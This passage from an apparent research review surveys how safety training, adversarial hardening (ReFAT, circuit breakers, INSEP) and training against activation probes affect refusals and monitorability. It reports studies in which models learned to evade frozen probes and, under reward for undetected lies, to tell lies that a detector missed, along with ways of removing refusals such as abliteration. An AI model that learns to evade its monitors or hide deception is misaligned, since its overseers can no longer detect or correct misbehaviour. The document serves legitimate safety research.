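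The AUROCs are probably too high. Lee and colleagues tested the frozen probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them, and a probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise a few hundred prompts. This may explain why the frozen probes reached 0.997 on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, while cross-validated probes on the original model reached at most 0.973. Reusing the prompts also makes the comparison with a text-only classifier, which had a cross-validated AUROC of about 0.84, too favourable to the probes.

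In a fairer comparison from the same paper, probes had AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 on three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on their safety-trained versions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the signal surviving harmful fine-tuning was already present after pretraining. This fits the earlier results for base models and explains why removing a model's refusals does not necessarily remove the signal.

*Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) describes a frozen-probe test of a 14-billion-parameter model before and after training meant to make it resist a jailbreak. In the paper, the probe classifying a jailbroken harmful prompt as benign counts as evidence that harmful and benign prompts have become less separable. Given the threshold result, a threshold shift could also explain the misclassification, so the test also needs AUROC or a refit probe.

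### Refusals lost above unchanged layers

Lee and colleagues' main experiment gives even stronger evidence that a model can stop refusing without losing the harm signal. They first copied the original model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, while it read the prompt and at every step of its answer. Doing this at any layer past a certain depth restored refusals, so the later layers could evidently still produce a refusal when they received the original activations.

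That suggested protecting the earlier layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers froze the first 18 of 32 layers and repeated the harmful fine-tuning on the rest. The model's refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from at least 92% to at most 1%, and the other five models lost their refusals too. The fine-tuning had found another way to prevent refusals in the layers it could change. (With only a few harmful examples in the training data, freezing did preserve many refusals.)

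Freezing the 18 layers failed as a defence against a determined attacker, but the result is encouraging for monitoring. The frozen layers were unchanged, so they computed the same activations as before for any given text. A probe reading one of them would have given every prompt the same score, and its threshold would not have needed to change, even though the model now refused almost nothing.

A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data could use this deliberately by freezing the layers up to the one its monitor reads. The customer's training could then change fewer layers, and the monitor would keep all the weaknesses it had on the original model.

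### How the training method affects refusal

Different kinds of safety training can also produce different refusal mechanisms from nearly the same data. In 2026, researchers trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on 16,000 everyday instructions and 4,000 safety examples. They used three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected responses much as DPO does.

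In all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the one from training with reasoning. The parts of the network that affected refusal also differed. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, while an MLP block did after training with reasoning. A stronger model wrote the reasoning, so that version was also trained on different text, and the training method may not explain the whole difference.

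These measurements concern refusal, so they don't show that any of the methods changed the harm signal. They matter most for monitors that read the end of the prompt, where the score partly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. A developer who switches training methods may need to replace such a monitor, even if the safety data stays the same.

### Latent adversarial training

The other kind of adversarial fine-tuning tries to make refusals harder to remove or bypass. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations directly, because searching for hostile prompts to train on takes a lot of computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) introduced a targeted version, in which the disturbance pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer.

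Each training step has two parts. With the model's weights fixed, the attacker looks for a disturbance δ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

choose δ to minimise −log *p*(harmful answer | *h* + δ), with |δ| ≤ ε

Here *h* stands for the activations at the prompt's tokens, and ε limits how far the attacker can push them. Then, with the disturbance still in place, training changes the weights to make a refusal more likely:

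change the weights to minimise −log *p*(refusal | *h* + δ)

The full loss also lowers the probability of the harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers at once and also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

The two-number example from earlier shows how this could affect a probe. The average harmful prompt scored +2.5 and the average benign one −2.5. A push of length 3 against the probe's direction lowers the harmful score to −0.5, so the prompt looks benign. Training could counter this by strengthening the signal. If the averages were 10 units apart instead of 5, the same push would lower the harmful score from +5 to only +2. Training could also spread the signal by adding an equal difference along a second direction, at right angles to the first. The averages would then be 7.1 units apart, and a push along the first direction would not change the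 difference along the second.

Both changes would help a refit probe. But the later layers could also learn to refuse at a lower score, without changing the activations the probe reads. The model would then resist attacks better but be no easier to monitor, and it would probably refuse harmless requests more often.

The published results can't distinguish these possibilities, because Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded and didn't test probes. In Llama-3-8B, an attack that starts the model's reply with a few compliant words succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after a combination of refusal training, disturbances to the input embeddings and latent adversarial training. After the combined training, the model still complied with 99.8% of a set of harmless requests, so it had not started refusing everything.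 Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) uses a fixed disturbance instead of searching for one, so it takes much less computation than earlier kinds of adversarial training. Yu et al. (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that removing the refusal direction approximates the most damaging disturbance an attacker could choose. For a harmful prompt, ReFAT therefore removes this direction from the activation, with the same subtraction that Llorente-Saguer used, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It does this by minimising −log *p*(refusal | *h*′), where *h*′ is the activation after the subtraction.

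This deletion can make the harmful and harmless averages coincide. A model that still refuses the right prompts must then distinguish them using something else, such as another layer or token, or a difference in the shape of the two groups. ReFAT should therefore favor models that keep several copies of the information, as the fail-closed training described earlier seems to have done.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, give some support to the view that such training leaves the signal readable. They write that ReFAT and similar methods leave harmful and benign activations separable, which is why an attacker can find a new refusal direction in the hardened model. They are criticising these methods as defences, but this separability would help a monitor. However, they argue only from how the methods work, not from a comparison of refit probes before and after ReFAT.

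### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, put activations into the loss itself. The method is also called representation rerouting. It compares the activations of the model in training with those of the original, on the same text:

loss on harmful text = max(0, cos(*h*_new, *h*_old))

loss on ordinary text = |*h*_new − *h*_old|

The first loss is zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one or points away from it. The second loss keeps activations for ordinary text close to their original values. The training is meant to disrupt the model's output when it begins to produce harmful content, whatever the prompt.

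This should make an old probe unusually inaccurate. In the two-number example, suppose training moves the harmful average from (4, 5) to (5, −4), at right angles to its old position, and leaves the benign average at (1, 1). The old probe's score for the harmful average would fall from +2.5 to −4.1, below the benign score of −2.5, so the probe would rank the two averages in the wrong order. This would be an extreme form of drift, and fitting a new probe would fix it. The new probe would do better than the old one did before training, since the averages are now 6.4 units apart instead of 5.

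Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so an old probe could be less affected if most of the movement is in directions it doesn't use. Monitors of answers are probably at greater risk than monitors of requests, because the method targets activations that accompany harmful content. According to Brugere and colleagues, circuit breakers withstand the removal of a single refusal direction, but not an attack that removes several. The hardened model's refusals therefore seem to depend on more than one direction, but this is only weak, indirect evidence about how well a probe could read harm.

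### Hardening that hides the difference

INSEP, the method Brugere and colleagues propose, takes the opposite approach to ReFAT. It trains harmful and benign activations to overlap along the refusal direction, which makes that direction hard to estimate. It is meant for models with public weights, where an attacker could otherwise estimate the direction and edit it out. Of these methods, INSEP conflicts most clearly with activation monitors.

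At several layers, INSEP takes the last token's activation and computes the direction from the benign average to the harmful one. It then measures how well the two groups separate along that direction:

*d* = (harmful mean − benign mean)² / (harmful variance + benign variance)

The loss includes *d*, so training lowers it. Three further terms preserve the model's refusals of harmful prompts, its answers to benign ones, and its refusals when an attacker has supplied the first words of a compliant reply.

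If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, then AUROC = Φ(√*d*). In the two-number example, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, *d* is 25/2 = 12.5 and AUROC is above 0.999. If training reduced *d* to 0.5, AUROC would fall to 0.76. A mean-difference probe at that layer would then be a poor monitor, and refitting it would not help, because INSEP recomputes the direction at every step.

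Other linear probes might still work. Suppose the harmful and benign averages differ by 1 in each of two numbers, but within each group the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01. Along the line between the averages, *d* is only 0.02 and AUROC is 0.56. A probe that reads just the second number separates the groups almost perfectly, and logistic regression can find such a probe, although the mean-difference recipe cannot. INSEP makes other linear probes less likely to work by repeatedly training on the prompts that are easiest to separate after correcting for such differences in variance.

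The model must still distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, because its refusals and answers depend on that distinction. Brugere and colleagues expect it to use structure that removing one direction cannot destroy. If that structure is nonlinear, or forms only in layers where INSEP doesn't reduce separability, linear probes at the trained layers could fail even though the model still distinguishes the prompts. That would count as erasure for those probes, though perhaps not for a more flexible classifier.

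INSEP had the best average score of seven defences on each of eight models, in a comparison that covered refusals under attack, answer quality and general ability. For a model with public weights, stronger refusals may be worth the loss of a monitor, because anyone who runs the model can leave the monitor out. A company that keeps its weights private has much less to gain, since its users can't edit the refusal direction, and it could lose a monitor that it controls.

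## Training a model on its monitor's scores

INSEP and circuit breakers both put activations into the loss, but neither trains a model on a monitor's output. Developers have a reason to try this, because a probe can sometimes detect a lie that someone reading the reply would miss. Training on the probe's score could then reward honesty in cases where human graders can only reward replies that seem honest. However, models optimised against a monitor can learn to evade it.

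### How probe-guided training works

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses probe scores as the only signal about which answers are bad. For harmfulness, the researchers started with an abliterated Llama 3 8B and an early Mistral 7B chat model without refusal training, both of which answer most harmful requests. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from BeaverTails, giving each token the label of its whole answer.

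At each training step, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight benign requests. The probe reads layer 19 at every token of those answers, and training changes the model to reduce

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + *z*) + β × KL penalty

where *z* is the probe's score, which is positive for text it classifies as harmful. The first term is a hinge loss. It reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower, so training stops pushing on text that is already well inside the benign side. The KL penalty covers only ordinary instructions, and the stored BeaverTails answers serve only to fit the probe.

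In the two-number example, the average harmful activation scored +2.5 and the average benign one −2.5, so their hinge losses are 3.5 and 0. If training subtracts (2.1, 2.8) from every activation, every score falls by 3.5, which puts the harmful average at −1 and brings its loss to zero. The two averages are still five units apart, and the model's output may be unchanged.

Updating the probe removes the reward for such a shift. After each step, the researchers trained the probe further on the current model's activations for the same stored answers. In the example, the activations for the stored harmful answers have shifted as far as those for the model's own answers, so the probe's boundary shifts with them and the loss returns to 3.5. To lower it again, training has to make the activations for the model's own answers differ from those for the stored harmful ones, for example by making the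 model write something harmless.

### Frozen and updated probes

The frozen probes failed much as in the example. When their loss was zero, the model's answers still scored above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The probes' scores for harmful and benign answers had both fallen, until the harmful ones were on the benign side of the old boundary.

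The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 requests from a separate set, ClearHarm, and the AUROC of refit probes on stored answers. The "16 probes" monitor is more flexible. It reads nonlinear features of the activations and flags a token if any of the 16 probes fires.

| Training signal | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: refit AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: refit AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
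| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 16 probes, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

Updating the probes changed the models' behaviour a lot but barely changed how well a refit probe could detect harm. The models trained against frozen probes therefore learned to evade those probes without erasing the signal they read. The individual harmfulness scores are rough because the test had only 40 requests. When the researchers retested the Llama model trained on one updated probe, using the same requests, it scored 0.35 instead of 0.22.

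Fitting a new probe after every step worked about as well as updating the existing one, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the probe current as the activations change. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) reports the same pattern for the same three treatments of the probe. It also reports that a new probe still separated harmful from benign activations at every layer.

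A monitor fitted before this training would probably stop working. The updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees over the run, more than the harmfulness direction turned in any of the ordinary updates described earlier. A company that trained a model this way should expect to refit its monitor afterwards.

The researchers also compared probe-guided training with DPO. Probe-guided training gave Mistral a better balance of safety and ability when every method used the same 750 pairs of answers, but DPO had roughly caught up at 5,000 pairs. Probe-guided training had its clearest advantage when an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Under that attack, Mistral scored 0.66 after DPO on 750 pairs and 0.03 after training on one updated probe.

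### What the models write instead of refusing

A probe's score can mark an answer as bad without showing what a good one would be. The models trained on updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful requests. Many answers reinterpreted the request. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable.

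Some replies were worse than a refusal. One reply to a request about manipulating someone into suicide began by calling it a wonderful topic, then gave advice on supporting a suicidal person.

A large share of the responses, particularly from Mistral, was broken text, such as a sentence repeated over and over. StrongREJECT counts broken text as safe because it doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so some of Mistral's improvement comes from these responses. The tests of general ability don't reveal this because they contain no harmful requests. The trained models fully or partly refused at most 6% of the safe requests from XSTest, so they had not become much more cautious in general.

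The lack of refusals makes models trained on updated probes more resistant to abliteration, which changed their harmfulness scores by no more than 0.07 but raises the original Llama's from 0.09 to 0.76. Their safety evidently didn't depend on the refusal direction. A monitor that reads the end of the prompt might do worse on these models, since such monitors usually work partly by detecting that the model is about to refuse.

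The safety was also fragile. The researchers fine-tuned four of the trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and all four became harmful again. The model trained on 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 8B, which had conventional refusal training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. A developer who trained a model further after the probe-guided stage could lose the benefit without noticing.

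### Honesty under pressure

The honesty experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, with its refusals intact. The researchers trained the probes on honest answers and on lies that models had been instructed to tell, and the probes read 16 layers at once. They then tested the trained model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that elicits a model's belief with a plain question, then pressures the model to contradict it.

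When the probes were updated during training, the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with 16 linear probes. The trained models kept their general ability and their answers stayed coherent. When asked for a social media post proving that the Earth is flat, one trained model listed the usual claims and rebutted them.

These gains are probably a little too high because, for each method, the researchers saved the model after every step and reported the version that scored best on these same 100 prompts, provided it kept 95% of its general ability. With so few prompts, the ranking of the three methods is also uncertain. But the rise from 0.47 is large enough that at least some of it is probably real.

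### Whether a refit probe would catch the model's own misconduct

In models trained on updated probes, refit probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harm, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 in the starting models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The researchers conclude that training on a monitor need not undermine later monitoring, and the evidence supports this for text that someone has already labelled.

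But those figures come from 250 stored answers per class, which the trained model read but did not write. A developer wants to know whether the probe would fire when the model itself writes something harmful. Training pushed down the scores of the model's own answers, while the stored answers kept the probe working. The model could meet both conditions by writing harmless text, or by representing its own harmful text differently from harmful text written by others. In the second case, a refit probe could classify the stored answers perfectly and still miss harmful text the model writes.

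The AUROC on stored answers can't show whether this happened, but there is no sign that it did. Judges who saw only the text rated the answers as much less harmful, so most of the lower scores probably reflect real changes in what the models wrote.

The researchers ran further tests on four collections of examples, and AUROC never fell more than 0.06 below its starting value. In one collection, the untrained version of the model had written the answers, which makes them closer to the trained model's own writing, though the trained model still didn't write them itself.

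The results on MASK are the least reassuring. Probes fitted to instructed lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 on MASK before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. Training did little damage, but the probes were already poor at recognising lies told under pressure, which matter more to a developer than lies told on request. The figure of 0.98 to 0.99 applies to instructed lies, which are easier to detect.

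In a version of the "bomb" recipe, a probe refit on the trained Llama gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", even though it rated the whole answer as benign. The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept remains detectable, but here too, a probe that had only learned alarming words would give the same result.

A better test would make the trained model misbehave and then apply the probe. The Llama models that became harmful after fine-tuning on harmless data would suit this test, because they write harmful answers of their own. The researchers measured how harmful those answers were but reported no probe scores for them.

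### Probes that choose the training examples

A developer can also use a probe to choose between finished replies, without sending the training signal back through the activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this with Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The researchers used a probe to label the least toxic reply as preferred and the most toxic as rejected, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they repeated the process with a text classifier instead.

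The probes read replies that the model generates, so this experiment comes closer to testing a monitor of the model's own behavior. Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic.

| What chose the preferred reply | Toxic replies after training | Refit probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, refit probes worked worst on the model that had never been trained on a probe's judgements. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe-chosen pairs tends to preserve the features the probe reads, because the model needs them to tell preferred replies from rejected ones.

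The low AUROC after classifier-based training may come from how the probes were tested, which is a simpler explanation than partial erasure by ordinary output-based training. The same text classifier chose the training pairs and supplied the labels for testing the probes. Once a model has been trained to avoid high classifier scores, the replies still labeled toxic may be borderline cases or classifier mistakes, which would be harder for a probe to separate even if the signal were intact. Wehner and Fritz also trained each model only once and describe the results as noisy. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% means very little.

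They also added a frozen probe's score to the loss while fine-tuning on toxic comments. The share of toxic replies was 35% with this penalty and 38% without it. The frozen probe's AUROC was 0.942 with the penalty and 0.974 without it, while a refit probe had an AUROC of 0.973. The penalty slightly reduced the frozen probe's AUROC and hardly changed the model's behaviour, a milder version of what happened with harmfulness.

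### When undetected lies pay

None of these experiments strongly rewarded the model for continuing to misbehave. Cundy and Gleave (2025) did so in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They assumed labellers would prefer a pleasing lie to the truth unless a lie detector alerted them, so they gave an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1, and a detected lie −1.

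The data were 65,000 conversations in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one example, a finance chief asks whether an app has had any problems, and the instructions mention that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the data. It affected training only through the labels, which the simulated labellers assigned with the probability

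P(prefer the lie) = e^R(lie) / (e^R(lie) + e^R(truth))

This formula gives an undetected lie a 73% chance of beating the truth and a detected lie a 12% chance, although the paper gives about 5% for the detected lie.

Cundy and Gleave then trained some models on these pairs with DPO, and others with GRPO and a reward model trained on the same labels. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the GRPO models lied in over 85% of their replies. The DPO models lied in under 25% of replies at realistic detection rates, and their lying increased only gradually as the detector got worse.

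The rewards alone don't explain so much lying. If a detector catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2 × (1 − *t*) − 1 × *t* = 2 − 3*t*

Lying beats the truthful reward of 1 only when the detection rate *t* is below one third. At a detection rate of 70%, lying would earn −0.1 on average, so honesty would be better. The GRPO models must have learned to favour lies that the detector missed, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that these models nearly always evaded the detector used in training. GRPO makes this possible because the model tries many replies and learns which ones score well, whereas with DPO it sees only one fixed pair of replies per question.

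A stronger KL penalty also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, lying fell towards zero as the penalty grew, because the penalty kept the model close to its fairly honest starting point. With a weak penalty, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector at least that accurate, along with strong regularisation, methods that limit exploration, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

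The probe could still partly separate lies from truthful replies after the model learned to evade it. In one run, 93% of the model's replies were lies, and nearly all of them scored below the threshold used in training. Many still scored well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

The experiment is deliberately harsh, because it rewards an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. In the harmfulness experiments, no part of the loss rewarded harmful answers, and harmless text could lower the probe's loss. Commercial training could fall anywhere between the two. For example, if users give high ratings to false reassurance, training on those ratings would create an incentive like the one Cundy and Gleave studied.

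### Probes that read a frozen copy of the model

Cundy and Gleave's detector always read the original model's activations, whichever model wrote the reply. This prevented the trained model from evading the detector by changing its activations without changing its text. Their GRPO models still evaded the detector, so this protection isn't enough when undetected lies are rewarded.

Training a model on its monitor's scores worked better in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), where the aim was to reduce false factual claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes finds claims that are probably false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each one. A second set of probes, run on a frozen copy of the original model, scores the retractions and corrections. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring responses more likely. A separate judge checks that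 the responses are readable and on topic.

The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model making fewer of them. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrected claims themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by roughly 31%. The method is attractive mainly because computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using a large language model with web search.

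The reward probes also worked on the trained model. In the one run they checked, Prasad and colleagues used the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's to pick the best of 32 responses, and the success rates were essentially the same. The probes that find false claims read the trained model's activations while it wrote its own answers. About 85% of the claims these probes flagged were false, and they flagged 56% of all false claims.

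This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a monitor can still detect a model's own errors after the model was trained on related probes, but it has two limits. Prasad and colleagues give no comparable figures from before training, so the probes might have caught more errors then. The reward also applied to how the model handled claims that the first probes had already flagged, so the model had little to gain from evading those probes.

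Prasad and colleagues think their model did not learn to evade the reward probes because learning to correct its mistakes was easier. They add that further optimisation might change this. Their results are consistent with Cundy and Gleave's if a frozen copy makes evasion harder but a model's incentives still determine whether it learns to evade.

### The dispute over training on internals

Some researchers think developers should not train a model on its monitor's scores at all. The best-known statement of that view is Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), which Byrnes (2026) quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on how it got there or on the tools that reveal this, because training on those tools teaches the model to defeat them.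 Developers use the tools to detect misbehaviour, so they would lose the ability to detect it where that matters most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2022, which Byrnes also quotes: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If a detector catches some bad thoughts but not others, training against it will reduce the ones it catches and leave or encourage the rest.

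Byrnes agrees with both about straightforward training of language models, but makes an exception for systems that keep beliefs and desires separate, as he thinks the brain does. In such a system, a monitor could read the beliefs while its reward changed only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the monitor reads. He concedes that the system could still, by chance, deceive in a way the monitor misses, and the reward would then reinforce that deception. Cundy and Gleave's results show that a frozen copy has roughly the same strength and weakness.

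*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* supports interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's 2026 argument that the benefits and risks of training on internals both need more empirical research. The case for this research starts from the fact that every training target, including human ratings of text, is a stand-in for what developers want. Models learn to exploit those ratings too, but nobody concludes that developers should stop training on outputs. Internals might also capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

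The comparison with outputs is imperfect because a developer who trains on outputs can still check the internals afterwards, while one who trains on both has less left to check with. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, wants to develop a training method based on such tools, so it has an interest in whether this kind of training works. But it accepts that the naive version, training directly against a probe, makes the probe fail without fixing the behaviour.

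Using separate tools for training and monitoring would help only if a model that learned to evade one did not also evade the other. Wehner and Fritz kept two probes out of training and found that they still worked afterwards, with an AUROC of 0.938 after training on one probe and 0.994 after training on ten. But the held-out probes were the same kind as the training probes, fitted to different samples of the same data, and the model had shown little sign of evading the training probes either. The result therefore does not show whether the held-out probes would have caught a model that had learned to evade the training probes.

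The sharpest disagreement is over updated probes. A model can easily evade a frozen probe, but the evasion tends to be shallow, and a refit probe can read the signal again. Updating the probe changes behaviour because it removes the reward for shallow evasion, but training can then reward only evasion that refitting can't undo. Updating might therefore do the most damage to monitoring in the long run, even though it works best in the short run.

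The measurements so far show little such damage. Probes refit after training did about as well when the model had been trained on updated probes as when it had been trained on frozen ones, though some later layers became harder to read when the researchers fitted a new probe at every step. But the training was very short. The harmfulness runs used at most 800 answers (50 steps of 16), and the honesty runs at most 480. OLMo 3's supervised stage alone uses thousands of times as many examples, so these experiments are weak evidence about what sustained training on updated probes would do.

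## Signals of truth, withheld knowledge, deception and test awareness

Most of the evidence so far concerns harmful requests, where the label depends only on the input. Other signals depend on the model: whether it represents a false statement as false, what it would answer if it didn't refuse, whether it is about to deceive someone, and whether it treats a conversation as a test. Refusals depend on a signal of harm, which is a reason to expect that signal to stay readable after ordinary safety training, but there is no comparable reason to expect this of the other signals.

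### True and false statements

Wu and Wei built their truth dataset from Wikidata facts covering 37 relations, such as birthplaces and political parties. For example, they paired the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with a false one that replaces the Army with the Marine Corps. The wrong answer is always true of someone else, so a probe has to rely mostly on what the model has learned about the person.

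They fitted new probes to the last token at each released stage of OLMo 3. The table gives the probe error, 1 − AUROC.

| Model | Labels | Base | Post-trained stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

Post-training made truth easier to read at every number of labels. With a million labels, the supervised, DPO and final models were within 0.002 of each other, so the whole gain came from supervised fine-tuning. With 1,000 labels, DPO further reduced the error from 0.16 to 0.14 in the 7B model, but did not reduce it further in the 32B model.

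Pretraining had a much larger effect. With a million labels, the 7B model's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model. The truth signal therefore forms mostly in pretraining, as the harm signal seems to.

The result was the same at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, probe error in the instruction-tuned models was 0.60 to 0.87 times that in the base models. The difference in the number of labels needed was larger. According to Wu and Wei's fitted curves, a probe on an instruction-tuned model needs about one eighteenth as many labels as a probe on a base model to get halfway from chance to its best error. That ratio is an extrapolation, since the halfway points are below 32 labels, the smallest training set they used.

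One possible reason is that post-training changes where the model gathers information about a statement more than how much information it has. Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message and read the signal at its last token. A model trained to answer users may have gathered that information by then, which would make the signal easier to find with few labels.

Two models seem to be exceptions to the pattern. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, while the trend in smaller Qwen3.5 base models predicts 0.032 for a base model of that size. But nobody measured such a base model, and predictions from these trends were often wrong by more than 0.005, so this is very weak evidence of a loss.

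### Which directions carry over

Wu and Wei fitted a new probe to every model, so their results don't show whether a probe fitted to an earlier model still works. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether directions found in a base model still work after post-training. Their main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, its official instruction-tuned version, and a version with only supervised fine-tuning.

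To test for a truth signal, they showed each model four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a fifth for it to label. They computed the mean-difference direction between true and false statements at the last token, using five datasets on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and tested it on a sixth. On the instruction-tuned model, the base model's direction was 81% to 99% accurate, depending on the dataset, and the model's own direction was 82% to 99% accurate. The two never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction changed the post-trained models' answers about as effectively as using their own directions.

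Refusal directions carried over much less well. The next table shows the results when Du and colleagues removed different refusal directions from the instruction-tuned model or added them to it. Each figure comes from 100 prompts.

| Refusal direction taken from | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 98% | 0% |
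| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned model. It affected the supervised model more, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%, but removing it left refusals of harmful requests at 99%. So some transfer is possible, but a direction that controls refusal before post-training may be of little use afterwards, even though a truth direction from the same base model still works.

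Du and colleagues also looked at where the models store facts. They copied activations from a true statement into the model's processing of a false one, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded where this moved the answer from FALSE towards TRUE. The locations that affected the answer were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama models. Copying activations from the base model into a post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to keep the old representations of facts usable and add new ones that the base model cannot use.

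Du and colleagues' results on confidence were less informative. Post-trained models are often more or less certain of their answers than base models, so they compared "entropy neurons", which adjust a model's certainty without changing which word it ranks first. These were mostly the same neurons in both kinds of model, so they don't explain the difference in certainty. Nobody fitted a confidence probe before post-training and tested it afterward, so it's unclear whether one would still work.

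### Answers that a model refuses to give

Refusal training teaches a model not to state certain things, and it could do this by removing the knowledge or by blocking its expression. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether the knowledge remains, using questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's people or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They used jailbreaks to get numerical answers from two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B-Chat. Then they gave each model the harmless prompt "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation, and trained a linear probe on the last token to predict the jailbroken answer.

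In the larger, 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the probe's predictions for occupations typically correlated at about 0.7 with the jailbroken answers, and some correlations exceeded 0.9. Correlations for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 across models. The two smaller models generally had lower correlations. The jailbroken answers need not be true, and many of the questions have no good answer, so the correlations only measure how well the probe predicts what the model would say.

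Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the base models, which answered without a jailbreak, and applied them unchanged to the chat models. For many attributes of countries and occupations, these probes predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the chat models did. They did poorly for political figures and invented personal names, but the chat-model probes often did too. A base-model probe may therefore do poorly because there was never a stable signal to carry over.

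The old probes may look better than they are, because correlation ignores a constant shift or stretch in the predictions. If post-training raised every predicted IQ by 20 points, the correlation would stay the same, much as AUROC does when only the threshold shifts. Shrivastava and Holtzman also reported results from the layer where each probe did best on the evaluation data, which makes all the probes look somewhat better.

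The models may also not hold these beliefs at all. A country's wealth is easy to read from activations and probably correlates with a model's answers about IQ, so a probe could predict the answers from wealth alone. Shrivastava and Holtzman have some evidence that the models use something like the probed quantity. They asked the larger Gemma model to compare pairs of occupations, and the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.7 with the probe's predictions for IQ and for the share of women. However, a model that answered every such question from a general impression of status would give the same result.

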